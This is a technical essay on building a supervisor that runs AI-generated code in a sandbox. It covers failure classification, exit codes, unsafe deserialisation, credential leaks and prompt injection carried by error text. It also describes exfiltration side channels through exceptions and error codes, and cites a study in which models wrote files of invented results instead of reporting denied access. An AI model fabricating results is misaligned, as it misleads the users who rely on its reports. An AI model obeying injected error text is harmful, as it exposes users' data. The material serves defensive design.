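If anyone changes a figure after the approval, the digest changes and the broker refuses to send the file. Naming the destination in the approval stops the broker from reusing it to send the same table elsewhere. The supervisor can also include the file's size and digest in the result record, its structured message about the run.

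The hand-over fails if the supervisor checks the file by name and copies it afterwards while a process in the executor is still running.

| Step | Supervisor | Process left in the executor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks `regions.csv` and finds a short table of totals | |
| 2 | | Puts a list of customers under the same name |
| 3 | Copies `regions.csv` and sends it | |

The supervisor correctly checked one file but sent a different one. The process could also have substituted a link to a file that only the supervisor can read, such as its settings. Sandlock avoids the same race for network addresses. Stopping the processes that can write files prevents the change, and checking the copy protects the analyst even if the supervisor missed one of those processes.

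A matching digest shows that the analyst approved these bytes, not that they are safe to open. A spreadsheet program may treat a cell in a CSV file as a formula, which would make it another trusted program that runs instructions from the executor's output. For a table of totals, the supervisor can read the region names and numbers from the copy, reject anything else, and write a new file from those values. It has to do this before the analyst sees the table, because the new file will have a different digest.

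## How can the supervisor report exactly what went wrong?

If `regions.csv` never appears, somebody has to find out why. In the first version of Anthropic's Managed Agents, engineers saw only a stream of events and could not tell a bug in the loop from a lost packet or a dead container. Other evidence can distinguish these faults. If the loop numbers its events, a gap in the numbers shows that a packet was lost. The program that manages the host's containers can report whether the container is still running. If it is, and the events stopped without a gap in the numbers, the fault is more likely to be in the loop.

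The supervisor can collect such evidence because it started the executor and runs outside it. It puts its findings into a result record, a structured message that contains how a run ended and what the run produced.

### Five kinds of failure

A failed run belongs to one of five classes, and each calls for a different next step.

| Outcome | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| `program_error` | The script asks for a column named `region`, but the heading in the spreadsheet is `Region` | Return the error to the model, which can correct the code |
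| `limit` | The script makes several copies of the orders and runs out of memory | Process less data at a time, or ask the operator for a higher limit |
| `refused` | The script needs a host that isn't on the allowlist | Use a permitted operation, or ask the operator to permit this one |
| `infrastructure` | The host loses power while it is preparing the container | Run the same code in a new executor, if the first attempt had no outside effects |
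| `unknown` | The connection to a remote executor breaks while the script is running | Find out what happened before trying again |

Confusing these classes wastes work. If a host failure reaches the model as an ordinary error, the model may rewrite a correct script. If the supervisor classifies the misspelt column as an infrastructure failure, it will rerun the same script on the same data and get the same error each time.

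Refusals are harder to classify because a script often continues after one. For example, a charting library may try to download a font, fail, and draw the chart with another font. So the supervisor should list every refusal in the record, whatever the outcome. If the script stops soon after a refusal, the supervisor has no direct evidence that the refusal caused it to stop. It can label the outcome `refused` if the error that ended the script matches a refusal in its own log, and `program_error` otherwise.

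The record should also use different error names for a forbidden file and a missing one, or the model may conclude that the spreadsheet doesn't exist. Strands Agents, a library for building agents, has a separate error for a missing path so that developers can distinguish it from a permission problem or a failed connection.

### What a time-out can mean

A time-out may belong to any of three classes: the script used up its time, the infrastructure failed to respond, or the supervisor can't tell which. In an older version of its library, the sandbox provider E2B used a single exception, `TimeoutException`, for a sandbox that had expired, a request that took too long, a process that passed its deadline and some unknown cases. A label distinguished the four, but a program that caught the exception without reading the label would treat them all the same.

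Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) framework for evaluating models, now distinguishes between the causes of a time-out. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxes*, a time-out error has a `reason` field with four possible values.

| `reason` | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `command` | The command reached its own deadline |
| `no_response` | The sandbox did not answer, and the command may still be running |
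| `unknown` | The sandbox software cannot tell, for example because one timer covers both cases |
| None | The sandbox software does not classify time-outs |

The distinction affects test scores because many coding benchmarks count a program that runs out of time as a wrong answer. If the sandbox fails to respond during four of 100 tasks, a benchmark that counts every time-out as wrong could lower the model's score by four points even though the model made no mistake. With the new field, the benchmark can report those tasks as errors and leave them out of the score. UK AISI cautions that even `command` may be an inference from the exit code and the elapsed time.

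### When can the supervisor try again?

A retry is safe if the first attempt changed nothing outside the executor, or if the change is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Replacing the totals in a regional report is idempotent, but adding a row to the report or sending a message is not.

The supervisor can sometimes tell from the phase in which a run failed whether a retry could repeat an action. If the run failed during setup, the generated code hadn't started, so a retry won't repeat any of its actions. If the code had started, the supervisor needs to know which requests reached outside services. The broker can track them by writing one log entry before it sends a request and another when the reply arrives.

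| Broker's log | State of the outside service | Can the script run again? |
|---|---|---|
| No request | Unchanged by this run | Yes |
| Request and reply | Known from the reply | Yes, if the request is idempotent or the broker can return the stored reply |
| Request without a reply | Unknown | Only if the request is idempotent, or after checking with the service |

This method covers only the effects that pass through the broker. If the script can also send requests through a general proxy, the proxy's log may show which hosts the script reached but not what it changed there.

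Before retrying, the supervisor must also make sure that the first attempt has ended. Otherwise, after a `no_response`, two copies of the script might run at once and both post the totals. If the first executor's machine is unreachable, the supervisor cannot stop the script, but the broker can refuse any further requests from that run.

By default, Inspect allows software that provides a sandbox to retry a command at most twice if the connection to the sandbox is unreliable, with a time limit of up to 60 seconds for each attempt. Developers have to set `timeout_retry=False` for a command that is not idempotent. When Inspect's Docker sandbox finds that the command itself reached its deadline, it reports the time-out without retrying. Retrying by default is reasonable for evaluations, where most commands change only a disposable container. A service that sends reports or payments should retry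 only the operations that a developer has marked as safe to repeat.

### The result record

Suppose the analyst's script reads the orders, creates an empty output file and then fails because it looks for `region` instead of `Region`. The supervisor might produce this record, in which the error text is abbreviated:

```json
{
  "version": 1,
  "run_id": "run-2041",
  "phase": "run",
  "outcome": "program_error",
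  "exit": {"code": 1, "signal": null},
  "limit": null,
  "refused": [
    {"operation": "connect", "target": "fonts.example:443", "count": 1}
  ],
  "stdout": {"text": "Read 10000 orders\n", "bytes": 18, "dropped": 0},
  "stderr": {"text": "Traceback ...", "bytes": 412, "dropped": 0},
  "files": [
    {"name": "regions.csv", "bytes": 0, "sha256": "e3b0...b855"}
  ],
  "timings_ms": {"setup": 420, "run": 3180, "cpu": 2950},
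  "claimed": {
    "exception": {
      "type": "KeyError",
      "message": "'region'",
      "frames": [
        {"file": "/workspace/report.py", "line": 41, "function": "main"},
        {"file": "/workspace/report.py", "line": 23, "function": "totals"}
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

A frame is one of the function calls in progress when the exception occurred. Here, `main` had called `totals`, and the error was on line 23. The supervisor observes most of the other fields itself, but some also contain values that the executor chose.

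| Field | Contents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| `version` | The version of the record's format | Supervisor |
| `run_id` | The run that this record describes | Supervisor |
| `phase` | How far the run got: `setup`, `run` or `collect` | Supervisor |
| `outcome` | `completed` or one of the five failures | Supervisor's conclusion from the evidence |
| `exit` | The exit code, or the signal that ended the process | Supervisor |
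| `limit` | The limit reached, with its value | Supervisor |
| `refused` | Each refused operation, its target and the number of attempts | Supervisor observed the refusals; the executor chose the targets |
| `stdout`, `stderr` | Ordinary output and error output, with the total bytes and the bytes dropped | Supervisor counted the bytes; the executor wrote the text |
| `files` | Name, size and digest of each output file | Supervisor measured them; the executor chose the names and contents |
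| `timings_ms` | Time for setup, the whole run and actual computing | Supervisor |
| `claimed` | The exception's type, message and frames | Executor |

Keeping the executor's account under `claimed` makes it harder for a developer to mistake it for fact. The script can invent or hide an exception. Exit code 0 shows that the process ended normally, but a script that catches every error and then exits will also return 0, with an empty table.

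Whether a field counts as observed also depends on where the supervisor runs. For an ordinary child process, the kernel gives the exit code directly to the supervisor. In a microVM, a helper program inside the VM has to report it, and code that has taken over the guest kernel could falsify the report. The exit code therefore belongs under `claimed`, but the supervisor can still observe when the whole VM stopped.

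The supervisor may not know about some refusals. When Sandlock's supervisor or a proxy refuses a connection, it can log the attempt. But when Landlock refuses to open a file, the kernel returns an error to the script without involving the supervisor. The supervisor then learns of the refusal only if the script reports it or the supervisor has access to a kernel log of such refusals.

### The case of exit code 137

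A Linux process either exits with a code from 0 to 255 or is ended by a signal. A parent that waits for its own child can tell which happened. A shell has only one number to report either outcome, so by convention it reports a signal as 128 plus the signal's number. Signal 9, which a process cannot catch or delay, therefore becomes exit code 137.

The code in *Include command output when sending timeout to model (#3576)*, which appears to be a copy of OpenAI's Codex source code, follows this convention of adding 128 to the signal number, and uses 124 for a time-out. Neither 124 nor 137 is reliable evidence of what happened, because a script can exit with either code itself. The standard Linux program `timeout` also returns 137 instead of 124 if it has to use signal 9.

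The analyst's script might exit with code 137 because it ran out of memory, because the supervisor stopped it at its deadline, or because the script exited with that code itself. The supervisor can distinguish these cases using three observations.

| Cause | How the process ended | Kernel's count of memory kills | Supervisor's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory exhausted | Signal 9 | Rises | No kill sent |
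| Time-out | Signal 9 | Unchanged | Kill sent at the deadline |
| Script exits with 137 | Exit code 137 | Unchanged | No kill sent |
| Script sends itself signal 9 | Signal 9 | Unchanged | No kill sent |

To tell whether a script was killed by SIGKILL or exited with code 137, the supervisor has to wait for the script's process directly. If it starts the script through a shell, it may receive exit code 137 in both cases. For a direct child, Python's `subprocess` library returns -9 for the signal and 137 for the exit code.

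For the second observation, the supervisor places each executor in its own cgroup, the kernel's unit for resource controls. The `oom_kill` counter in the cgroup's `memory.events` file tracks how many processes the kernel has killed because memory ran out. The supervisor reads this counter before and after the run, and only then deletes the cgroup. For the third, the supervisor logs the time and reason each time it decides to stop a run.

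Suppose the script had a memory limit of 2 GB and a deadline of 60 seconds, and signal 9 ended it after 12.4 seconds. The counter rose from 0 to 1, and the log contains no kill. The supervisor can report a memory failure:

```json
"outcome": "limit",
"exit": {"code": null, "signal": 9},
"limit": {"name": "memory", "allowed_bytes": 2000000000, "kills": 1}
```

If the script's last printed line is "Connection timed out", the supervisor includes that line in the output but doesn't use it to decide which outcome to report.

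The kernel may also kill a script that was within its limit if the host runs short of memory. A second counter in the same file, `oom`, records how often the executor reached its own limit. If only `oom_kill` has risen, a shortage on the host is the more likely cause, and the supervisor should report the outcome as `infrastructure` rather than tell the model to use less memory.

The numbers can be misread in other ways. When memory runs out, the kernel may kill a helper process instead of the script that started it. The script then often exits with code 1, and only the counter shows that memory ran out. A script can also finish just before the supervisor's kill arrives. If the kernel reports an exit code of 0, the script completed its work, even though the log has an entry for the kill. The kernel can also send signal 9 when a process reaches a fixed limit on processor time. The supervisor's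 log then has no entry for the kill, but the processor time in the record will be at the limit.

If signal 9 ended the process and none of these explanations fits, the script may have killed itself, or an administrator may have killed it. The supervisor should then report the signal with the outcome `unknown`.

### Why an exception arrives as text

A Python exception is an object in the memory of the process that raised it. It refers to its class, the values passed to it and the stack frames, which refer to each function's local variables. The supervisor has none of these objects in its memory, so the executor can send only a description of them.

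Python usually sends objects between processes with `pickle`, which turns an object into bytes and rebuilds it at the other end. By default, `pickle` keeps an exception's class name and the values passed to it, but drops the frames and any earlier exception that led to this one. To rebuild the exception, the receiving process must have the same class and call it with the stored values. This fails if the script defined the class itself, because the supervisor has no such class. It can also fail when both processes have the class. For example, if an exception class takes a region and a file name but stores one combined message, `pickle` will call it with one value when it needs two.

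Python's standard library works around the missing frames in its process pools, which spread work over several worker processes. The worker turns the traceback, the printed list of frames, into text and sends it along with the pickled exception. The parent rebuilds the exception and attaches the text as its cause. If nobody handles the exception, the programmer sees the worker's traceback first:

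```
_RemoteTraceback:
"""
Traceback (most recent call last):
  ...
  File "/workspace/report.py", line 23, in totals
KeyError: 'region'
"""

The above exception was the direct cause of the following exception:
```

This preserves what a programmer usually needs, although nobody can inspect the local variables afterwards. It is safe in a process pool because the parent and the workers trust each other.

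The supervisor must not unpickle data from the executor, because pickled data can name functions for the receiving process to call while it rebuilds an object. Hostile code could use this to act with the supervisor's rights. Checking the object afterwards is too late, because the functions have already run. The executor should send plain data instead, such as JSON, in which a value can only be text, a number, true, false, null, a list or a set of named fields. The supervisor keeps an exception name such as `"KeyError"` as text and never looks up a class by that name.

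A related problem arose in OpenSSH after login, when the child process had to pass its whole state to a successor with the user's rights. Provos and colleagues had the child send the state to the privileged monitor, which left the part that needed decoding for the new child to unpack. Damaged data therefore could not harm the monitor. A supervisor that must handle a complex format, such as a chart or a saved model, can likewise have a second executor read it and return only a few simple values.

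Jupyter, the notebook software, also separates the program that runs the code, called the kernel, from the user interface. It normally encodes messages between the two as JSON, but its documentation describes `pickle` as a common alternative. Both sides sign each message with a shared key, which keeps outsiders from inserting their own. However, generated code runs inside the kernel's process and can presumably find the key there, so a valid signature doesn't make a message safe to unpickle. An operator who uses a Jupyter kernel as an executor should keep to JSON.

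### Reading the executor's messages

A small wrapper in the executor can catch the script's exception and send the supervisor a JSON description of it. JSON avoids the danger of `pickle`, but the supervisor still has to validate the message strictly.

1. It reads at most 64 KB and rejects anything longer.
2. It parses the message as JSON and rejects repeated field names and deep nesting. Python's parser accepts repeated names and keeps the last value, while another program might keep the first, so two parts of the system could read the same message differently.
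3. It checks each field against a fixed list of names, types and maximum lengths.
4. It copies the accepted values into `claimed`.

The limits should leave room for ordinary errors. A function that keeps calling itself can produce about a thousand frames before Python stops it. The wrapper can send the total number of frames along with the first ten and the last forty, which normally contain the useful information.

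If the message fails a check, the supervisor leaves `claimed` empty and records that the executor's message was invalid. It can still report the exit code, limits and timings, because none of them came from the message. OpenSSH's monitor ends the connection after an invalid request, but the supervisor has nothing to end if the invalid message is a final report and the script has already stopped.

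Jupyter recommends lenient parsing, in which both sides tolerate unknown message types and extra fields, so that a new version doesn't break older software. This makes sense when many independent teams write kernels and interfaces. An operator who installs the wrapper and the supervisor together can update both at once and has little reason to accept unknown fields. The `version` field helps other programs that read the record later.

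The wrapper also needs a channel separate from the script's printed output. If it printed its JSON as the last line, a library's warning could appear after it and break the format, or the script could print a similar line by accident. Jupyter sends printed text and the reply to a request through different sockets. On Linux, the supervisor can open an extra pipe for the wrapper's message before the executor starts. The separate pipe prevents accidental mixing but does not prove that the wrapper wrote the message, since generated code in the same process can also write to the pipe.

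The supervisor has to read all the pipes while the script is running. A Linux pipe normally holds 64 KB, and a program that writes to a full pipe waits until another process reads from it. A script that prints 10,000 orders of 80 bytes each writes 800 KB. If the supervisor waits for that script to exit before reading, it will wait until the deadline, kill the script and report a time-out that the supervisor itself caused. Once the supervisor has saved all the text it needs, it should keep reading, counting the remaining bytes and discarding them.

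### Output from an interrupted run

Output from before a crash can show how far a script got. OpenAI's *Shell*, a guide to the tool that the company's models use to run commands, tells developers to return partial output when a command times out, and to keep the output of failed commands so that the model can work out how to recover. The Codex change mentioned above added the command's output to the time-out message, which had previously been only "error: command timed out". Microsoft's sample code for the same tool kills the process, then collects what remains in its pipes before returning a result.

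The last printed line the supervisor receives may come from well before the line where the script stopped. When Python writes to a pipe, it normally collects text in a buffer and sends it in larger pieces. Signal 9 ends the process before it can send what is left in the buffer. The supervisor can avoid this by starting Python with the `-u` option, which turns the buffer off but slows scripts that print a lot.

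If a script runs out of memory halfway through writing `regions.csv`, the file may contain four of seven regions and still look like a valid table. The supervisor should treat every file from an unfinished run as incomplete. A script can make it clearer which files are complete by writing each one under a temporary name and renaming it when the writing has finished.

The supervisor may also truncate the output, because a script can print too much to store. Inspect keeps the last 10 MB of each stream by default, so if a script prints a 12 MB table, the first 2 MB are lost, including the column headings. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* warns that the command still counts as successful and that its output "may be silently incomplete", which matters most when another program parses it. It recommends writing large output to a file, because reading a file over the 100 MB limit raises an error instead of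 returning part of it.

When output has to be truncated, it makes sense to keep the end for errors, since Python prints the traceback last. The record should state that output is missing and from which stream. *ToolResponse*, the result format of a library for running shell scripts, has separate truncation marks for ordinary output and error output. Byte counts are more informative than a yes-or-no mark because they show whether ten bytes or ten million are missing.

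### What existing error formats preserve

None of the following formats has separate fields for everything in the result record above, but each preserves some of the distinctions.

| Format | What it keeps apart | What it loses or merges |
|---|---|---|
| Jupyter | The exception's name, message and traceback; printed output; a restarted kernel | Limits, refusals and infrastructure failures have no classes of their own |
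| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | A faulty request and a failed tool | One mark covers every kind of tool failure |
| Inspect | A slow command and an unanswered request; expected and unexpected errors | Shortened output can look complete |
| Anthropic's code execution tool | A failed program and a failed tool | One kind of time-out looks like a failed program |
| `execute` in Managed Agents | A returned string and a tool-call error | Any other distinction, unless the string has an agreed format |

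Jupyter reports exceptions in the most detail, with the name, message and traceback in separate text fields. A dead kernel can't send such a reply, so the interface checks for one by sending short messages that a healthy kernel returns unchanged. Each kernel process also has its own session identifier, so a new identifier shows that the kernel has restarted. The analyst's script would then have lost its variables and would have to load the orders again. Jupyter once had a third status, `aborted`, for failures without details, but the project now discourages it because it did not prove useful.

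In MCP, a tool that runs and fails returns an ordinary result marked `isError: true`. An unknown tool name or a malformed request produces a protocol error instead. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), client programs should pass tool errors to the model, which can often correct its request. They may also pass on protocol errors, which the model is less likely to fix. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide to one of the official software libraries, says the model never sees protocol errors. The type of error can therefore determine whether the model gets a chance to correct itself. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* proposed moving invalid arguments, such as a flight date in the past, from protocol errors to tool errors, and the current specification does so.

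The `isError` mark doesn't distinguish a refused connection from a failed program. But an MCP tool can also return structured data in a format it declares in advance, and client programs should check the data against it. A supervisor that offers its executor as an MCP tool could send the whole result record this way.

Some software makes its own errors look like the executor's. nbclient, a program that runs Jupyter notebooks automatically, can respond to a time-out by creating an error formatted as a kernel reply, with an exception name and traceback that the developer chose in advance. This is convenient for programs that expect a reply from the kernel, but a later reader cannot tell that the kernel never sent one. The Model Context Protocol specification advises that a time-out arising in the client's own software should not look like an error received from the other side.

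Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a tool that runs commands in a container on Anthropic's servers. In a 2025 example from Anthropic, a program that uses an undefined variable returns a normal result with exit code 1 and the error message in its error output. If the tool itself is unavailable, the response contains an error code and no program output. Anthropic's *Module*, a reference page for its Ruby library, lists five such codes for shell commands. They cover invalid input, an unavailable tool, too many requests, execution that takes too long, and an output file that is too large.

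Anthropic reports time-outs in two ways. When a whole call to the tool takes too long, it returns the error code `execution_time_exceeded`. When Python code that can call other tools exceeds its own 90-second limit, it returns a normal result with a non-zero exit code and the message `detection_timeout` in the output. A developer who checks only the error codes will miss the second case. Searching the output for the message is not fully reliable, because a program could print the same word. OpenAI's shell tool avoids this ambiguity by reporting either an exit code or a time-out in a separate `outcome` field, although neither outcome describes a container that died.

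In Managed Agents, `execute` returns a string. The string can contain a full result record in JSON, but the interface doesn't require one, so each tool's developer has to decide how to report a refusal, a limit or missing output. If the string is only `Killed`, the loop that receives it can't determine the reason.

In Managed Agents, Claude decides whether to retry after a container dies. Inspect withholds unexpected infrastructure errors from the model and ends that test with an error. This protects the score, while a service that runs for hours needs a way to continue. But the model usually can't tell from a dead container whether the broker had already posted the regional totals. The supervisor can check the broker's log, so it should decide whether a retry is safe and include that decision in the string it returns.

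## Which diagnostics should the model see, and can they be trusted?

When the analyst's script fails on the misspelt column `region`, the model needs the column's name and the line number to correct the code. If the supervisor returns only "the run failed", the model has to guess. But the supervisor can't safely pass on everything the run printed, because error text can expose a password or a customer's address to the model provider, or expose the model to a prompt injection in the data that caused the error.

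### One failure, three readers

The model has to decide what to do next, the user wants to know whether the answer is usable, and the operator has to repair the service. If the exchange-rate service rejects the broker's key because it expired at midnight, the supervisor can give each of them a different message.

| Reader | Message |
|---|---|
| Model | `rates_unavailable`, error e-7Q4K. The fault is outside your program. Do not retry. Report the totals in their original currencies. |
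| User | Exchange rates are unavailable, so the table shows each region in its own currency. For help, contact support and quote e-7Q4K. |
| Operator | e-7Q4K, run-2057, 00:14 UTC. `rates.example` answered `GET /latest` with status 401. Key `rates-prod` expired at 00:00. |

The shared identifier lets support staff find the operator's entry from the user's message. It should be random and give no access by itself, since it will end up in emails and screenshots. The operator's entry includes the key's name but not its value. The supervisor writes all three messages from what it and the broker observed, so none contains text from the executor.

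A user who programs may also want the traceback, though rewriting it in plainer words may not help much. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), a study of Python error messages rewritten by language models, notes that in earlier work such explanations could be clearer but didn't reliably help people debug. An analyst who doesn't program mainly needs to know what is missing from the table.

### Does error detail help a model repair its code?

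Olausson, Inala and colleagues studied this early on in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023). Adnan and Kuhn (2026) report in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* that the earlier study found self-repair often brings only modest gains after accounting for the compute it uses, and that feedback quality limits those gains.

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared kinds of feedback directly. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4 and Qwen2.5 on the same 572 faulty programs, from short exercises to functions from real software projects. The table shows the average share that the models repaired in one attempt.

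| Feedback | Repaired |
|---|---|
| A fixed message that the code is wrong | 53.1% |
| Warnings from a program that checks code without running it | 49.2% |
| Failing tests, with error traces and expected outputs | 57.9% |
| Advice from a model that had seen the correct solution | 62.9% |

Test results beat the fixed message by only 4.8 points, and the code checker's warnings did worse than no detail. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, the checker flagged unused arguments, while the model used the traceback to find the extra argument that had caused the crash. The models tested date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones may use feedback better.

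Adnan and Kuhn explain why a traceback helps with some faults more than others. A crash usually stops the program close to the fault, as with the misspelt column. If the script instead adds up the wrong column, it runs to the end, and only a test that knows the right total can catch the error. The traceback then points to the line in the test that compares the totals, wherever the fault is. They express the difference with mutual information, the number of bits by which an observation reduces uncertainty about something:

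```
I(L; b)  ≤  I(L; y)  ≤  I(L; τ)
```

Here L is the faulty line, b is the verdict (pass or fail), y is the value the program returned, and τ is the trace, which contains the variables' values at every step. The order holds because the trace determines the returned value, which in turn determines the verdict. If 32 lines are equally likely to contain the fault, finding it takes 5 bits of information, and a verdict supplies at most one bit. The formula limits how much information a trace could add, but a model may not be able to use all of that information.

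Adnan and Kuhn let four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, try up to five repairs per program using ordinary error messages. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, 79% of the remaining failures were wrong results that a test had caught. The models then retried those tasks, either with a trace (variable values written into the failed program as comments) or with fresh attempts and no feedback. They repaired 299 of 1,014 failures with traces (29.5%, although the paper's abstract gives 26.7%) and 227 with fresh attempts (22.4%). On the competition problems of LiveCodeBench, they solved 22 of 449 with traces and 29 with fresh attempts, a difference that could be due to chance.

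More detail did not always help. On BigCodeBench, showing a trace for every failing test repaired 261 programs, fewer than showing one trace, and used 28% more tokens than ordinary repair. *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (Haque, Babkin and colleagues, 2025) had also found mixed results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where prompts with traces beat prompts without them in only two of six comparisons.

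None of these experiments isolates the effect of a crash's traceback. Dai and colleagues tested each faulty program with both the fixed message and the test results, but the test results included failing inputs and expected outputs as well as error traces. *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents* (Krishnamurthi and Flatt, 2026) comes closer by removing detail from the type errors that coding agents receive. This lowered the repair rate, according to *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026). Type errors are mismatches between kinds of data, so the result may not apply equally to other crashes.

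For the analyst's script, the evidence supports sending the model the exception's type and message and the relevant lines of the script, one failure at a time. A full trace is worth considering only when the script runs but gives a wrong result.

### How secrets enter diagnostics

A trace with variable values can help repair a program, but it can also expose whatever those variables hold. An ordinary Python traceback shows file names, line numbers and source lines, but not the values of local variables. Many error-reporting tools add those values, and a function that sends a web request often has a variable called `token` or `headers` that may hold credentials.

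Secrets can also enter the diagnostics through library logs and error messages. An HTTP library's debugging log may include the authorisation header. Some services take the key as part of the URL, and the library may repeat that URL in an error message. When Python's `subprocess` module raises an exception for a failed command, the message contains the whole command line, including any password among the arguments.

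The broker can expose the real key to the script by forwarding its own errors. An exception from its HTTP library may contain the key, and some services repeat part of a rejected key in their replies. The broker should therefore catch every exception, keep the permitted details in its own log, and return a code from a fixed list.

Careless logging is more dangerous in agents because the agent loop often sends printed output to the model, whereas in an ordinary program that output might reach only the developer's terminal. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are add-ons that combine instructions with code, and found 1,708 security issues in 520 of them. Among the 1,371 issues in skills that were vulnerable rather than malicious, 73.5% came from debugging statements that printed credentials.

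Checking the final answer would miss most such leaks. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five models on 100 scenarios each and found that secrets reached logs and the inputs of outside tools in more than 60% of cases, but almost never appeared in the answer to the user. Logs also have readers other than the person who caused the error. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that when several agents share a conversation history, one agent's detailed tool errors can reveal the system's internal workings to the others.

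### Redacting secrets or never recording them

Redaction searches text for secrets and replaces them before anyone reads it. A pattern can match keys with a known form, such as GitHub tokens that begin with `ghp_`, but not a password that looks like an ordinary word. It also misses altered copies of a secret. Chen and colleagues describe a developer who put a secret in a skill's code in Base64, a reversible encoding that changes every character. Redaction can also remove harmless text, such as a file's digest, which looks much like a random key.

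The broker can search for the exact keys it holds, which produces fewer false alarms but still misses encoded or split copies. Hostile code can create such copies on purpose, so redaction mainly protects against accidental leaks.

The alternative is never to log the secret, by having the broker record only listed fields, such as the time, run, operation, host, status and key name. If a service later adds a secret header, that header stays out of the log without anyone writing a rule for it. The operator may lack a detail needed to explain an unusual fault, but can then reproduce the fault with a test key and fuller logging.

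The keys are kept outside the executor, so the analyst's script has none to print. Redaction is still useful in case somebody left a key in an input file. Neither method protects the orders, which the script has to read.

### Instructions inside a valid record

Suppose the script converts a column of the spreadsheet to numbers, and one cell contains a sentence that a customer wrote. Python's error message quotes the cell, so the customer's text reaches the model even though the script contains nothing malicious.

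The text still contains the customer's words after the supervisor validates it and copies it into the `claimed` part of the result record. Hostile code can also place instructions in the names of files, functions and exception types.

FIDES, a system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels data to track how far it can be trusted. A structured tool result can have a single label or one for each field, so the supervisor could label an exit code it observed itself as trusted and the exception message beside it as untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that in such systems, anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted.

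Having a second model summarise the message doesn't make it trustworthy, because the customer's text may influence the summary. For this reason, *SPA* (2026) labels the output of an isolated model without tools according to everything that went into it. As with the customers' comments, the supervisor can reduce the danger by accepting only a few fixed answers from that model, such as "wrong type" or "missing column".

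Xu and Wu found that even well-meant instructions in error text can strongly affect a model. They tested five OpenAI models on 24 tasks in which a login had expired and the models had a tool for logging in again. When the error text contained only the cause, the models completed 82% of the tasks on average. When it also included an instruction to run a terminal command, which the models could not run, the average fell to 45%. GPT-6 Astra's completion rate fell from 75% to 6%.

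Xu and Wu then had a small model delete such instructions from the errors, and completion rose back to 82%. On 764 real error messages, the same filter removed the instruction from all but 12, though it often changed other wording too. The filter could help with badly written errors, but an attacker could write text meant to mislead the filter too.

Where the error appears in the conversation can also affect how well the model recovers. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For ten of them, advice about a failed call worked better in a new user message than at the end of the tool's result. But the advice always quoted the error text, so the new message put words from a tool where the user's requests normally appear. A safer version would put only the supervisor's own sentence in the new message and leave the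 quoted text in the tool result. The experiment did not test this version, and it might work less well.

### What an error reveals by occurring

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading untrusted text. One model writes a program from the user's request and never receives the untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads that text. An exception message that quoted an email or a spreadsheet cell could break this separation, so the planning model must not receive any message that depends on untrusted data. It can still revise its program if it is told which step failed.

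However, the failure itself can reveal information. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CaMeL paper demonstrated side channels in its own system. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a side channel that works through exceptions. If a program raises an exception only when a secret meets some condition, whether the exception occurs reveals one bit per run.

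For example, a script might stop with an error if a certain customer spent more than €10,000, and otherwise request exchange rates. The exchange-rate service's operator could tell whether the customer had spent that much from whether the request arrived, even though the request contained no order data. Tallam and Miller propose returning success or failure as an ordinary value, so that the program can continue the same way after either. The service would then receive the same request in both cases, but only if the later steps and their timing don't depend on the value.

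Fixed error codes can also leak information. A hostile script that can trigger any of 16 codes can convey log₂ 16 = 4 bits per run, or 25 bytes in 50 runs. A single free-text message of 500 characters could convey far more. Fewer codes and a limit on repeated runs reduce the leak but don't eliminate it.

### Two errors under opposite policies

An operator could give the model every detail of a failure or only a fixed error code. Suppose one script looks for `targets.csv`, which nobody supplied, and another tries to download a font from a host that isn't on the allowlist.

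| Policy | Missing file | Refused connection |
|---|---|---|
| Full detail | Complete traceback, variable values and a listing of every directory | Host, rule number, whole allowlist and proxy address |
| Fixed code | `not_found` | `failed` |
| Selected detail | `not_found`, line 12, `/inputs/targets.csv`. Available in `/inputs`: `orders.csv` | `refused`. This run may not connect to `fonts.example`. Retrying will not help. |

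When a forty-line script opens five files, the fixed code `not_found` alone doesn't identify which one is missing. Xu and Wu's results seem to favor the fixed code, because models recovered in 98% of cases when a call named something that didn't exist, whether the error gave the cause or only "Operation failed." But in those tests the model had just made a single call and could see the wrong name in it.

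Woo and colleagues count a missing file as an ambiguous error, because the right response may be to try another path, run another command or report the problem to the user. A list of the supplied files helps the model choose, and it reveals little, since the script can already list `/inputs`. For a path outside the permitted directories, the script should get the same answer whether or not the file exists on the host. Otherwise, it could use the errors to find out which files the host has. If the executor has its own view of the file system, the script gets a missing-file error for any file outside that view.

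A generic error has a worse effect for the refused connection, because the model may take it for a temporary fault and retry, which only produces more refusals when a policy is the cause. In Xu and Wu's tests of a service that had reached its rate limit, the models completed 59% of the tasks after "Operation failed." and only 5% after an error that stated the cause. The generic message did better there because retrying would have worked.

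Woo and colleagues tested a case closer to the analyst's, in which a service denied a coding agent access to the data it needed. Two Qwen3 models each attempted six tasks, with and without a note explaining that a retry could not fix the problem and that the agent should tell the user. The agent could see the service's own error in both conditions. With the note, it made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the note, the smaller model reported the problem in 67% of its runs and wrote files of invented results in 33%, while the larger model did each in 50%. Twelve runs per condition is a small sample, but invented sales figures could harm the analyst more than a missing table.

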